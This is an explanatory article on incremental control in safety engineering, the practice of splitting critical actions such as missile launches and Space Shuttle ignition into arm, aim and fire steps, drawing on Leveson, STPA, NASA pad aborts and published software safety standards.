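# Incremental control: splitting critical actions into arm, aim and fire steps so that they can be checked and aborted

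## What incremental control is and where the idea comes from

Incremental control is the safety engineering principle of dividing a critical action, one that could do serious harm if it went wrong, into several smaller steps. After each step, the person or computer in charge can compare what happened with what should have happened, then continue, change course or stop. In the standard example, an operator arms a missile, aims it and then fires it. The missile doesn't launch until the last step, so the operator has two chances to notice a mistake before then. The same reasoning applies to opening a valve in a chemical plant, sending a large order to a stock exchange or installing new software on thousands of machines.

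The engineer Nancy Leveson described the principle in a short passage of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), under the heading "Design for incremental control". The passage has four requirements for designers, which are worth treating separately because a system can easily meet one and miss the others.

Incremental control gets its name from the requirement that the system perform critical steps incrementally "rather than in one control action". Leveson also wants the controller to be able to observe the system along the way and get feedback that tests the assumptions behind each decision. The design should provide compensating actions, which are commands that modify or abort what the controller has already started, and these must work before significant damage occurs. Designers should also reduce the time pressure on the controller, though Leveson qualifies this with "if possible" and applies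 it to controllability in general.

Most of the value of incremental control comes from combining separate steps with feedback and a way to abort. If a launcher has three buttons but no display, the operator knows no more when pressing the third button than when pressing the first. If it has a good display but no way to disarm the weapon, the operator can notice a mistake but cannot act on it. Even a design with all three features can fail under time pressure, because an operator who has four seconds cannot complete a check that takes ten.

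Leveson's argument for incremental control is based on control theory and is fairly strong, but the passage cites no experiment that compares an incremental sequence with a single command for the same task.

### The control loop behind the principle

Leveson treats safety as a control problem, and one of her examples, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, illustrates the basic terms. The captain was the *controller*, the person or computer that issues commands to a process and receives information about it. The process was the ship. Leaving the mooring was a *control action*, a command that changes the state of the process. The captain also had a *process model*, a set of beliefs about the ship's present state and how it would respond. The captain believed the doors of the car deck were shut, but they were open, and the ferry capsized. *Feedback* is information about the actual state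 of the process that reaches the controller, such as a lamp on the bridge that shows whether the doors are open. A *hazard* is an unsafe event or condition that can lead to a loss, here a ferry under way with its car deck open to the sea.

Put together, these make a loop. The controller issues a command, an actuator such as a motor or valve carries it out, the process changes, a sensor measures the change, and the measurement returns to the controller, who corrects the process model and chooses the next command. Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any such loop has to meet:

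- The controller has a goal.
- The controller can affect the state of the system.
- The controller has, or contains, a model of the system.
- The controller can find out what state the system is in.

A single irreversible command strains three of these at once. Once the controller issues the command, it can no longer affect the outcome. Its model has to be right at that moment, because any observation that might correct it arrives too late. If a designer splits the action into steps, the controller can act for longer and gets new observations while it can still use them. This gives it more chances to discover an error in its model before the error does harm, even though the controller itself is no better.

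Delay limits how much a designer can gain this way. Leveson lists three sources of lag. The actuator may be slow to respond to a command, the process may be slow to respond to the actuator, and the sensor may take readings only at intervals. Suppose a valve needs one second to move, the liquid in a tank needs three seconds to reach its new level, and the gauge takes a reading every two seconds. Up to six seconds can then pass before the gauge shows the effect of a command. An operator who gives the next command after four seconds may well be acting on the old level, and has then taken two steps based on one observation. The interval between steps therefore has to be longer than the total lag and leave the operator time to think, so reducing time pressure is necessary for incremental control to work, as well as helpful to the operator.

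### Why computers need it as well

Leveson says that incremental control makes a system easier for both humans and computers to control. It helps computers because they too have a process model, which consists of stored values and the rules that update them. Those values can be wrong, just as a captain's beliefs can. For example, the software that controlled the descent of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, mistook sensor noise for a sign that the craft had reached the ground, and shut down the descent engines while it was still above the surface.

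Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, mention a test pilot who gave the command to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway. The computer raised it, damaging the aircraft. Nothing in the account suggests that a part had failed. The software assumed, roughly, that a pilot who raises the gear is already flying, and did not check whether this was true.

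People and computers discover false assumptions differently. Leveson describes human problem-solving as a feedback process: the controller forms a hypothesis from the process model, tries a control action that will produce informative feedback, and uses that feedback to revise the hypothesis. A person can test an assumption this way even if no designer thought of it. Conventional control software tests only what its programmers wrote it to test, so splitting its actions into steps achieves little unless somebody has specified what the program should check between steps.

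### Arm, aim, fire

Leveson names the arm, aim and fire sequence as a common example but does not work through it. For a generic missile launcher, the three steps look like this.

| Step | What it changes | What the operator can still undo | What the operator can learn before going on | How to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | The weapon becomes able to fire. It stays on the launcher. | Everything | Which weapon is live, and whether its status agrees with the command | Make the weapon safe again |
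| Aim | The weapon or its guidance now points at a particular object. | Everything | What the object is, where it is heading, and what else lies in the line of fire | Drop the target, then make the weapon safe |
| Fire | The weapon leaves the launcher. | The launch, never. The impact, only if the weapon can still receive commands. | Nothing that could prevent the launch | No return to the earlier state. At best a compensating action, such as diverting or destroying the missile in flight |

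Once the operator fires, they can no longer prevent or undo the main effect. The earlier steps also carry risk. Leveson classes arming a weapon as a hazard-increasing command, one that moves the process into a more dangerous state, and making it safe as a hazard-reducing command. An operator who arms early and then spends a long time aiming gets more information, but the weapon is live throughout. Splitting an action therefore involves a limited rise in risk before firing, in exchange for the chance to discover an error before the much larger rise that firing brings.

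Suppose an operator believes a radar contact is an unmanned target drone, but it is an aircraft with a crew. With a single "fire" command, the operator presses once and the missile launches. The operator gets feedback only when the aircraft is lost. With three steps, the operator arms the weapon and then aims it. If the aiming display shows an identification signal from the aircraft, the operator can see the mistake before firing and make the weapon safe.

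The steps also catch different kinds of error. Leveson distinguishes a *slip*, in which someone means to press one button but presses another, from a *mistake*, in which someone presses the intended button but the intention was wrong. Requiring the operator to arm first prevents many slips from doing harm, because accidentally pressing "fire" on an unarmed weapon has no effect. It doesn't help when the operator mistakes an aircraft for a drone. Only information about the object can correct that mistake, and in this sequence that information comes during aiming.

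That last condition is easy to underrate. Slides from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, describe an accident that happened even though the pilot aimed before firing. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles between locations, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the one the pilot had chosen was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

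The pilot aimed at the right target for the test but had a false belief about the automation. Aiming at the aircraft ahead could not expose that belief, so having separate steps for aiming and firing did not protect against the error. Leveson observes elsewhere in her book that people who supervise automation must keep two process models accurate, one of the physical process and one of the automated controller. A sequence of steps can test both, but only if the designer makes the automation's choices visible in time. In this case, the software could have selected the missile at the aiming step and displayed the selection, giving the pilot a chance to see the word "live" before firing.

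### Where the idea comes from

Leveson does not claim to have invented the sequence, and she calls its use common, so the practice is evidently older than her description of it. She places her work in the tradition of System Safety, which American aerospace engineers developed in the 1950s for military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Her earlier book, *Safeware* (1995), surveyed that field, and *Engineering a Safer World* generally does not repeat the basic concepts covered there. She names two other sources for the specific ideas behind incremental control, one in the psychology of work and one in software engineering.

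The goal of incremental control comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error. According to Leveson, he held that people make errors all the time but usually detect and correct them before anything bad happens, so designers should focus less on eliminating errors and more on preserving people's ability to recover from them. In a system that preserves this ability, which Rasmussen called *error tolerant*, errors can be observed within an appropriate time limit and reversed before unacceptable consequences follow. Leveson extends this requirement to errors made by computers.

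Rasmussen also suggested that human error is often just an unsuccessful experiment "in an unkind environment", meaning one where a person cannot correct the effects of a bad attempt before they become unacceptable. This perhaps explains the purpose of incremental control most clearly, because an operator who makes a mistake while arming or aiming can correct it before firing. With a single "fire" button, the first attempt takes effect immediately, so the operator has no chance to correct it.

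Cockpit research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Leveson summarises, gives some support to the idea that people catch their own errors. In older and simpler aircraft, most pilot errors were errors of commission, meaning wrong actions that a pilot took directly. Pilots tend to check whether something they have just done had the intended effect, and with short feedback loops they repaired most of these errors before serious consequences followed. In more automated cockpits, errors of omission dominated. The automation changed something on its own, and the pilot, who had no reason to look, did not take the necessary action. The studies concern feedback in general and did not test staged commands, but they suggest that a step works best as a check when the operator deliberately takes it and expects to see a result. This is also a reason to doubt confirmation prompts that require approval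 but show nothing new.

The software side of the history begins with Matthew Jaffe, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft. Leveson cites his 1988 dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, when discussing commands that an operator enters in several steps. She considers a pilot who commands a computer, which in turn controls the aircraft or weapon. Such a sequence can stop partway through, so the designer needs rules for interrupting it and for telling the pilot.

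The 1989 report by Jaffe and Leveson shows how to write such rules precisely. It describes a program entirely from the outside, as a set of statements of the form

trigger ⇔ output

where the trigger is everything that has to hold for the program to produce the output. The arrow runs in both directions. The program must produce the output when the trigger holds, and it must not produce the output otherwise. Among their examples is a trigger in which an input I₁ causes the output only if an input I₂ came earlier and no input I₃ came in between. Reading I₂ as "arm", I₃ as "make safe" and I₁ as "fire", and writing t for the time of an event, the condition for a launch becomes:

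t(startup) < t(arm) < t(fire), with no "make safe" between t(arm) and t(fire)

So the effect of a "fire" command depends on the commands that came before it. A designer can add other conditions in the same way, such as requiring a fresh aiming solution. Jaffe and Leveson also require that each occurrence of a trigger lead to only one set of outputs, so that pressing a launcher's button once does not release two salvos.

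Their main interest was completeness. If a specification covers an input greater than 5, it must also cover an input of 5 or less, and no input at all. For the launcher, somebody must decide in advance what the software does when "fire" arrives while the weapon is unarmed, or when the operator arms the weapon and then does nothing for an hour. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) turned this work into criteria for finding errors in specifications, with particular attention to robustness and ambiguity. A University of Washington course slide, *Whence formulae?*, condenses several of the criteria into a checklist. One entry is that every state must have a defined transition for every possible input, including timeouts. This matters more as designers add steps, because each step adds an intermediate state in which an unexpected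 input can arrive.

### How it differs from redundancy and from a second signature

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job, so that the system still works when one of them fails. It does not protect against a wrong command. If a missile is aimed at the wrong aircraft, a second working firing circuit only makes the launch more likely. Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a gun that someone fires first in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but less safe in the mall. AVIATE lists redundancy, barriers, high component integrity and fail-safe design as the traditional approach, in which most of the design effort goes into coping with component failure. Chris Johnson also separates redundancy from incremental control in *Software Design and Hazard Reduction*, a lecture slide from Glasgow.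 He lists incremental control under "design for control", with intermediate states and monitoring, and redundancy under minimising single-point failures.

Incremental control can look like a multiple-input requirement on a control panel. Leveson recommends requiring multiple inputs for a command that can lead to a hazardous state, so that nobody issues it inadvertently. Two switches that an operator must throw together meet that requirement and are a sensible protection against accidental contact. They are still one step, because the operator learns nothing between the first switch and the second.

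A second person's approval is harder to classify. It adds a pause and another person's judgment, but usually no change in the process that either person can observe. Two officers who look at the same radar screen before a launch have the same evidence, and if the screen labels an airliner as a bomber, they will probably both believe it. This is an instance of Leveson's general rule that people who supervise automation cannot monitor it properly if their information comes only from the automation itself. An approver with an independent source, such as a direct line to another radar station, is a much better check than one who rereads the same display.

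One person working alone can practise incremental control, because it depends on splitting the action into steps, not on how many people approve it. If five people sign an order and a computer then executes all of it at once, the action still has only one step. A designer may combine incremental control with a second approver by having that person examine the evidence from the aiming step, which did not exist when the operator first decided to act.

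## Deciding which actions to split and which step comes last

Every extra step costs time, equipment and training, so designers cannot split every action. They have to find the few commands where a mistake would do serious harm and where a pause could expose it in time. One workable procedure is:

1. List every command that a person or computer in the system can give.
2. For each command, write down the conditions in which giving it, or failing to give it, would cause harm.
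3. Sort its effects into those the controller can undo with the opposite command, those it can offset only with a different command, and those it cannot undo at all.
4. Put the effects that nobody can undo as late as possible, after every step that might show the action to be a mistake.

### Finding the candidates

For the first two items, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook for practitioners. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with its commands and feedback. Next, they examine each command for ways it could cause a hazard. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act in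 those ways.

The list of commands comes from the diagram. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake computer is responsible for pulsing the brakes when the wheels skid. To detect a skid, it needs feedback such as wheel speed. Working from responsibility to command to feedback can reveal that a controller lacks information it needs, which is worth discovering before adding a pause.

An *unsafe control action* is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context if the surrounding conditions are as bad as they can be. There are four kinds:

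- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
- The controller gives a command that is unsafe in that situation.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete. Roughly, this is because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and if it does, the fault can only be in the command itself, its timing or its duration. Commands of the wrong size or direction count as the second kind, for example when the computer brakes too weakly or brakes harder on one side.

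Analysts write each unsafe control action as a statement with five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. In one example, the brake computer gives the brake command during a normal take-off, and the aircraft slows down after passing its decision speed, when it is too late to stop safely on the runway. The context has to be the real state of the aircraft, such as "during take-off". If the computer wrongly treats the take-off as a landing, that is a possible cause, which belongs to the last stage of the analysis.

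Under this rule, each context is a fact that would make the command wrong, so anyone designing a sequence can use the contexts as a list of what the controller should find out before the last step.

Leveson and Thomas also report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more. They are promoting their own method, and the handbook mainly refers readers to workshops at MIT for details of the comparisons. Even if the comparisons overstate its advantage, STPA is useful for choosing which commands to split, because analysts who work through its four kinds of unsafe control action have to consider the harm from *not* acting, which is easy to forget when the command is "fire".

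### Applying the four kinds to "fire"

In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson (2018) analysed a command much like "fire" for a hypothetical small rocket. The rocket's flight safety system ends the flight if the rocket strays from its permitted corridor. Mission control arms this system and sends it a termination signal if the flight has to end. The system then powers the termination devices, which is the equivalent of firing. The table compares Rising and Leveson's findings with the generic missile launcher from the previous section.

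| Kind of unsafe control action | "Fire" on a missile launcher | Power to the rocket's termination devices |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A hostile missile approaches and the operator does not fire at it. | The rocket nears the edge of its corridor and the system supplies no power. |
| Wrongly given | The target is an aircraft with a crew. | The rocket is flying safely, the system is in test mode, or the debris could hit people. |
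| Wrong time or order | The operator fires before aiming is complete, or after another aircraft has entered the line of fire. | The system supplies power out of sequence, or too long after the termination signal. |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single press of a button. It would apply to a gun that fires for as long as someone holds the trigger. | The system cuts the power before termination is complete. |

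Separate arm and aim steps help mainly with commands given wrongly or out of order. They don't help an operator who fails to fire when necessary, and they can make a late shot more likely. A designer who considers only accidental launches will therefore overestimate the benefit of adding steps.

Each new step also needs its own analysis. In Rising and Leveson's rocket, it is hazardous for mission control to arm the termination system during ground tests or to fail to arm it during launch. Mission control needs the "safe" command, which disarms the system, on the ground, but giving it in flight removes the protection. Preparatory steps can be deadly in themselves. In 2014, the spaceplane SpaceShipTwo broke up after its co-pilot unlocked the movable tail too early.

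### Sorting effects by whether they can be undone

Jaffe and Leveson recommend that designers review a program's outputs and classify them by whether they can be reversed, a distinction that the four kinds of unsafe control action do not make. In the simplest case, the program can switch a device on and off. Other outputs can be reversed only by "dissimilar outputs", which are different kinds of commands that cancel the effect.

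Their example is a warning to an air traffic controller that an aircraft is flying too low. Once the aircraft has climbed, the program should withdraw the warning, but how it does so may depend on whether the controller has acknowledged the warning, is still looking into it, or has already acted on it. So when an effect needs a different command to reverse it, the designer has to work out which command suits each situation that could have developed.

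Classifying effects is safer than classifying commands, because one command often has several effects. An operator who opens a valve can close it again, but closing it does not return the liquid that has already flowed out of the tank. If the liquid is water, a pump may return it. If it is a chemical that reacts with whatever is in the next tank, no command will restore the original state. The valve's movement, the transfer of water and the chemical reaction therefore belong in different classes, even though the operator gave the same command each time.

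An effect can also be reversible only while a particular component works. Jaffe and Leveson consider a program that can switch a device on, but can switch it off only after receiving a certain input. If the program can no longer receive that input, it can't switch the device off. Before classing an effect as reversible, a designer should therefore check what each way of reversing it depends on.

Designers who separate a command into its effects often find that only some of them are irreversible, and can then move those to the end. Launching the Space Shuttle, for example, included starting three liquid-fuelled engines, which computers could shut down again, and lighting two solid-fuel boosters, which could not be shut down.

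### The Space Shuttle launch, second by second

The Shuttle's main engines burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and stopped when valves cut off the supply. Each booster was a casing packed with solid propellant, which burned until it was gone. NASA started the main engines while the vehicle was still bolted to the pad, and lit the boosters only after computers had checked those engines. The NASA reference page *SRB Ignition* gives most of the sequence, in which "T" stands for the moment of booster ignition:

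- **Before the final countdown.** The ground crew removed a lock pin from each booster's safe-and-arm device, which blocked ignition until someone armed it.
- **T minus 9 minutes.** During a planned hold, the launch director and other managers asked their teams whether to go ahead, according to NASA's list of countdown milestones.
- **T minus 5 minutes.** The safe-and-arm devices rotated to the armed position.
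- **T minus 6.6 seconds.** The onboard computers started the main engines one after another, all within about a quarter of a second. NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort* explains that the intervals of 0.12 seconds eased stress on the system and allowed the computers to diagnose problems.
- **The next three seconds.** All three engines had to reach 90 per cent of their rated thrust. If any did not, the computers ordered an orderly shutdown and began making the vehicle safe.
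- **T minus 3 seconds.** If thrust had built up normally, the computers moved the engines to their lift-off position and sent the first of two "fire" signals to the booster ignition circuits.
- **T minus 0.** The computers lit both boosters and triggered the explosive bolts that held them to the pad.

The computers issued the booster ignition commands only if all three engines were at or above 90 per cent, no engine failure had been flagged, the ignition circuits had enough voltage and the ground launch system had not called a hold.

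The ordering was only partly a safety measure. When the engines started, their thrust bent the whole vehicle, and the tip of the external fuel tank moved about 25.5 inches (65 centimetres). The last three seconds of the count allowed for this movement. The delay also gave the computers time to monitor the engines under thrust, just before the step that depended on them.

This check was still necessary after an earlier test. On 2 June 1984, engineers fired Discovery's main engines on the pad for 18 seconds. An inspection afterwards found a damaged thermal shield in one of them, so workers replaced it. On 26 June, with the crew on board, a main engine failed to start.

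### The five launches that stopped

That was the first of five times the computers stopped a Shuttle launch after at least one main engine had ignited. The dates and most of the details below come from NASA's account of the pad aborts.

| Date of the attempt | Mission and orbiter | Moment of the stop | What the computers detected | Cause or repair | Lift-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 1984 | STS-41D, Discovery | 4 seconds before lift-off | A main engine had not ignited | Workers replaced the faulty engine | 30 August 1984 |
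| 12 July 1985 | STS-51F, Challenger | 3 seconds before lift-off | A coolant valve appeared to close too slowly | Faulty sensor | 29 July 1985 |
| 22 March 1993 | STS-55, Columbia | About 3 seconds before lift-off | Purge pressure in one engine was above its limit | Leaking valve | 26 April 1993 |
| 12 August 1993 | STS-51, Discovery | About 3 seconds after engine start | A fault in one engine's fuel-flow monitoring | Faulty sensor | 12 September 1993 |
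| 18 August 1994 | STS-68, Endeavour | 1.9 seconds before lift-off | Dangerously high temperature at an oxidiser turbine | Workers replaced all three engines | 30 September 1994 |

The accounts of the 1993 Columbia abort differ slightly. According to NASA's history, a fragment of rubber made a valve leak and one engine did not reach full power. The *STS-55 Space Shuttle Mission Report* is more precise about the trigger, stating that one of five check valves leaked and that the monitor registered a pressure above the limit of 50 pounds per square inch.

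If NASA had started the engines and boosters together, the Shuttle would already have been in the air when the computers detected each fault, because the faults took roughly three to five seconds to appear after engine start. Shutting down the main engines would no longer have stopped the launch, because the boosters would have kept burning. In 1984 the crew would have left the pad with one main engine not working. On the two launches where only a sensor was faulty, the Shuttle might have flown safely, unless the computers had responded to the false reading by shutting down an engine it needed.

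Once the boosters were burning, the crew had to use the procedures in NASA's *Mission Events Summary*, such as returning to the launch site, landing across the Atlantic or continuing to a safe orbit. In July 1985, Challenger passed its engine check on the second attempt but lost an engine on the way up, and had to continue to an orbit slightly lower than planned. Passing the check ruled out some failures but could not guarantee that an engine would keep running.

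The two sensor faults show how long a cautious sequence can delay a launch. Challenger launched 17 days after its false alarm, and Discovery launched 31 days after its false alarm in 1993. NASA could accept such delays because a Shuttle on the ground could usually wait. The same threshold would be much harder to justify for an action that has to happen at once.

Stopping a launch also carried risks. In 1984 the displays showed that the computers had not shut down one engine. The engine had never started, but for a while controllers and crew had reason to fear that it was still running, and NASA says that a single engine burning on the pad would have led to disaster. Meanwhile, an invisible hydrogen fire had broken out at the rear of the orbiter, and the astronauts would have run through it if they had evacuated immediately. The pad's fire suppression system dealt with the fire, and the crew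 got out later, soaked but unhurt. Putting the irreversible step last protected the crew from flying with a dead engine, but NASA also had to make sure they could survive on the pad after a shutdown.

### When splitting does harm

A rough inequality helps in weighing these costs. Let *p* be the probability that a command is wrong, *c* the chance that a pause reveals the error in time to stop it, and *L* the loss if the wrong command goes through. Let *D* be the average loss from delaying or needlessly stopping a correct command, and *R* the added risk from the state the process is in during the pause. Splitting the command is worthwhile if

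p × c × L > (1 − p) × D + R

Suppose a command is wrong once in a thousand times, a pause would reveal half of those errors, and each error would cost $10 million. The pause then saves an average of $5,000 per command. If the delay and added risk together cost more than that, the designer should keep the command as a single step or find a better place for the pause.

Designers rarely know these numbers. Rising and Leveson argue that nobody can accurately estimate a hazard's likelihood early in a design, so they compare designs by how severe each hazard is and how well engineers can mitigate it. The inequality is still useful because it shows that splitting can fail if *D* or *R* is too large, or if *c* is close to zero.

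**Some actions are dangerous to delay.** When a rocket is heading out of its corridor, every second spent on confirmation brings it closer to people on the ground. Rising and Leveson therefore list supplying power too late as an unsafe control action, even though ending the flight is irreversible. A sensible design completes the slow steps in advance. Mission control arms the termination system before it is needed, leaving only a quick final command.

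For similar reasons, Leveson and Thomas suggest that it can be better to let several operators abort an operation without going through a chain of command. They acknowledge that this can diffuse responsibility, because each operator may assume that someone else will act.

Software can cause the same kind of delay when it withholds a command until certain conditions hold, because a check meant to stop a mistaken command can also block a necessary one. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software prevents pilots from using them until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water. The software did not recognise the landing, the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, after a soft touchdown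 in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots increased engine power, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, and the aircraft instead accelerated until it hit a highway embankment.

An action should usually not be split if the state between the steps is more dangerous than the state before or after them. With neither of the Shuttle's two boosters lit, the vehicle stands on the pad, and with both lit it can fly. Lighting them one after the other would have left a period with only one lit, when a huge force would push on one side and nobody could turn it off. Two irreversible effects that need each other should therefore usually happen together.

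A command that is waiting to take effect can also be dangerous. Jaffe and Leveson recount an accident with a B-1A bomber during maintenance. Someone in the cockpit pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door during a test, and the computer issued the command while a mechanical block was holding the door open. Several hours later, after the maintenance was finished and the block had been removed, the door unexpectedly closed. It would have been safer if the door had closed at once, in front of the person who pressed the switch, or if it had stayed open with no command pending. Engineers fixed the problem by making all commands expire after a time limit.

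**Nothing new can be learned between the steps.** The Shuttle's engine check could not show how the boosters would behave under pressure, because they were not yet burning. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined enhanced film of the launch and found that the first small flame near a joint on the right booster appeared 58.788 seconds into the flight. More pauses between arming and lighting the boosters could not have revealed that flame, and a longer pause after engine start would only have kept the main engines running longer on the pad. Evidence about the joint had to come from outside the launch sequence, for example from inspecting boosters recovered after earlier flights.

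## Building the sequence so that no single command or fault completes it

Designers have to make sure that the steps of a split action are really separate. A launcher with three buttons for arming, aiming and firing can still launch on one command if its software accepts "fire" at any time. One fault can also launch it if a single chip drives the circuits behind all three buttons. Rules about the order of commands protect against a stray command, but protecting against a fault takes barriers that do not all fail for the same reason, which are harder to build and test.

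### The launcher as a state machine

A *state machine* describes a system as a set of states and the inputs that move it between them. The generic launcher needs at least four states: Safe, Armed, Aimed and Launched. One reasonable set of rules looks like this.

| Present state | Command | What the software checks first | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Arm | The launcher has passed its self-test and is not in maintenance mode | Armed |
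| Armed | Aim | A sensor shows that the weapon is armed, and the target data are recent | Aimed |
| Aimed | Fire | The weapon is still armed and on target, and nothing else is in the line of fire | Launched |
| Safe, Armed or Aimed | Make safe | Nothing | Safe |

If a command is not in the table for the current state, the software rejects it and tells the operator why. Pressing "fire" in Safe or Armed therefore has no effect. Every state except Launched has a way back to Safe.

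The third column lists the *prerequisite checks*, which test whether a command's conditions hold before the software executes it. These checks can show whether the equipment actually did what the operator commanded, which can't be determined from the order of past commands alone. Suppose the operator sends "arm" and then "make safe", but the arming relay sticks closed. Software that only records commands will show the weapon as safe while it is still live. If the software reads the relay's position, it can display the fault. This risk is also a reason to accept "make safe" even when the launcher already appears safe.

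Designers also have to decide what the system should do after it rejects a command. In the table above, the launcher stays in its current state. A stricter design returns it to Safe, because someone who presses "fire" before aiming has probably lost track of the sequence. The operator then has to start again, and for a defensive weapon the delay may be worse than the confusion.

### Removing one barrier at a time

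A state machine's rules are usually implemented in software, so a software error can break them. Engineers therefore also use *inhibits*, hardware or software barriers that block a hazardous function until they are removed. In the simplest electrical version, three switches are wired in series between the battery and the igniter of the missile's motor, and current reaches the igniter only when all three are closed. "Arm" closes the first switch, "aim" the second and "fire" the third, while "make safe" opens all of them.

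The launcher then has three inhibits left in Safe, two in Armed, one in Aimed and none once the operator has fired. In Aimed, a single short circuit in the third switch would launch the missile. No design can avoid this completely, since the last step has to complete the action. Designers can still require several inhibits to be removed, one at a time, to get from Safe to Launched, and keep the time with only one inhibit left as short as the operator's checks allow.

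Inhibits also make a system less likely to work when someone needs it. The NASA Office of Logic Design has collected an account of a Space Shuttle launch in which one of the circuits for firing explosive devices did not receive its three commands in the proper sequence. As designed, the circuit withheld energy from its devices, including those at the hold-down posts that kept the vehicle on the pad, even though the devices needed to fire at that moment. Investigators could confirm only that the "arm" signal had arrived.

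Shuttle engineers dealt with this by using two parallel circuits, each with its own "arm" signal and two "fire" signals. The inhibits within each circuit protected against accidental firing, and the second circuit protected against a failure to fire. The second circuit also added another way for accidental ignition to happen, though either circuit still needed two faults after arming. To shorten the time in which two faults could ignite a booster, the computers armed the ignition circuits only 15 seconds before lift-off.

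### What the published requirements demand

NASA's *SWE-134*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, is the most direct published version of these rules. It covers requirement 3.7.3 of NPR 7150.2D, which applies to software whose failure could endanger people or the mission. The requirement has twelve items, and the table paraphrases the ones most relevant to a sequence of steps and applies them to the launcher.

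| NASA's requirement | Consequence for the launcher |
|---|---|
| Software starts and restarts in a known safe state | After a power cut in Aimed, the launcher comes back in Safe |
| Software moves safely between predefined states | There is no route to Launched that skips Armed or Aimed |
| Software ends its functions in a known safe state | Shutting down the program leaves the weapon unarmed |
| Software rejects commands out of sequence if executing them could cause a hazard | "Fire" has no effect in Safe or Armed |
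| Software makes prerequisite checks before safety-critical commands | "Fire" works only if the weapon is still on target |
| No single software event or action can initiate an identified hazard | One corrupted message cannot take the launcher from Safe to Launched |
| Software responds to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazardous event | If the weapon arms without a command, the software restores the inhibits before anything can fire it |
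| Software can place the system into a safe state | "Make safe" works before launch |
| An operator needs at least two independent actions to override a software function | Bypassing a failed check takes two separate actions |

The remaining items require the software to detect accidental changes in its memory, check its inputs and outputs, and handle errors.

The rule about two independent actions applies when an operator overrides the software, not to every hazardous command. Overrides matter because a prerequisite check can be wrong, as in the thrust reverser accidents. Leveson warns that measures against operator error must not stop people from intervening in an emergency that the designers failed to foresee. An override lets them intervene, and the second action makes it hard to use by accident.

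NASA suggests several ways to make the two actions independent, such as a touchscreen followed by a physical button, or a confirmation followed by a verification code. It also accepts two buttons pressed at the same time. Like the separate arming step, these protect well against slips but do little against mistakes.

None of the twelve items in SWE-134 requires the operator to learn anything between steps. A script that sent "arm", "aim" and "fire" within one second could satisfy the rules about order and prerequisites, and nobody would have time to notice a mistake. Software can therefore meet all twelve items without giving the operator incremental control.

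The US Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) covers many of the same topics as NASA's list in an appendix of generic requirements and guidelines. It has separate entries for designed safe states, the return to a safe state, power-up, the cancellation of processing and the initiation of hazardous functions. Its entries for feedback loops and positive feedback mechanisms make it a useful supplement to NASA's list. Its "two person rule" is a requirement for developing the software, not for having a second operator at the launcher.

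The handbook also applies its concern with intermediate states to system modifications. If a change could stop partway and leave people at greater risk, the board that oversees changes should control the intermediate steps. A launcher with new firing software and old aiming software is in such a state, even though nobody has given it a command.

*MIL-STD-1901A*, a US military standard, covers the ignition system itself. It requires the system to block arming unless there is a valid launch or confirmation that someone intends to launch. The system must not be susceptible to *common-mode failures*, in which one cause defeats several protections in the same way. It must also have no single point of failure before or at the start of arming, and it must delay arming for as long as operations allow. Where possible, environmental forces must enable the safety features. Launch acceleration is an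 obvious candidate because a stored missile does not experience it.

The rule about late arming is mostly compatible with arm, aim, fire, in which the operator arms first, because "arm" can refer to two different things. An operator can arm the launcher, which makes its aiming system and fire button usable, while the motor's igniter stays blocked. The igniter arms automatically after the operator has confirmed the launch. The operator gets time to aim, and the most dangerous component is armed only briefly.

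*MIL-STD-1901A* also bars manual arming of the ignition safety device unless operations require it and a reviewing authority specifically approves it. If manual arming is allowed, people in the field must be able to disarm the device easily. SWE-134 is stricter than the military standard about the software's behaviour in every state but less strict about shared causes of failure, so a designer who follows only one of them could leave a serious gap.

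### Easy to make safe, hard to make dangerous

Jaffe and Leveson provide a precise way to compare the route to danger with the route back. A program may have several alternative triggers for the same output. A condition that appears in all of them is a *prerequisite* for the output, so losing an input that is a prerequisite blocks the output.

Their path criterion uses this fact in opposite ways for dangerous and protective outputs. Losing an input should block the way to a dangerous output but never the way back to safety. For the launcher, with ∧ meaning "and" and ∨ meaning "or", the triggers could be:

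launch ⇔ armed ∧ aimed ∧ "fire" received

make safe ⇔ operator's command ∨ supervisor's command ∨ contact lost

A launch requires every condition in the first line, so losing any one prevents it. The second line has no prerequisites. If the operator's console fails, the supervisor can still make the weapon safe, and if both lose contact, the launcher does so itself.

Suppose each of the three conditions in series works 99 per cent of the time when needed, and they fail independently. All three will work for a launch about 97 per cent of the time (0.99³). All three ways to make the weapon safe will fail together only one time in a million (0.01³). The designer has accepted that about 3 per cent of intended launches will fail in exchange for a very reliable way to make the weapon safe.

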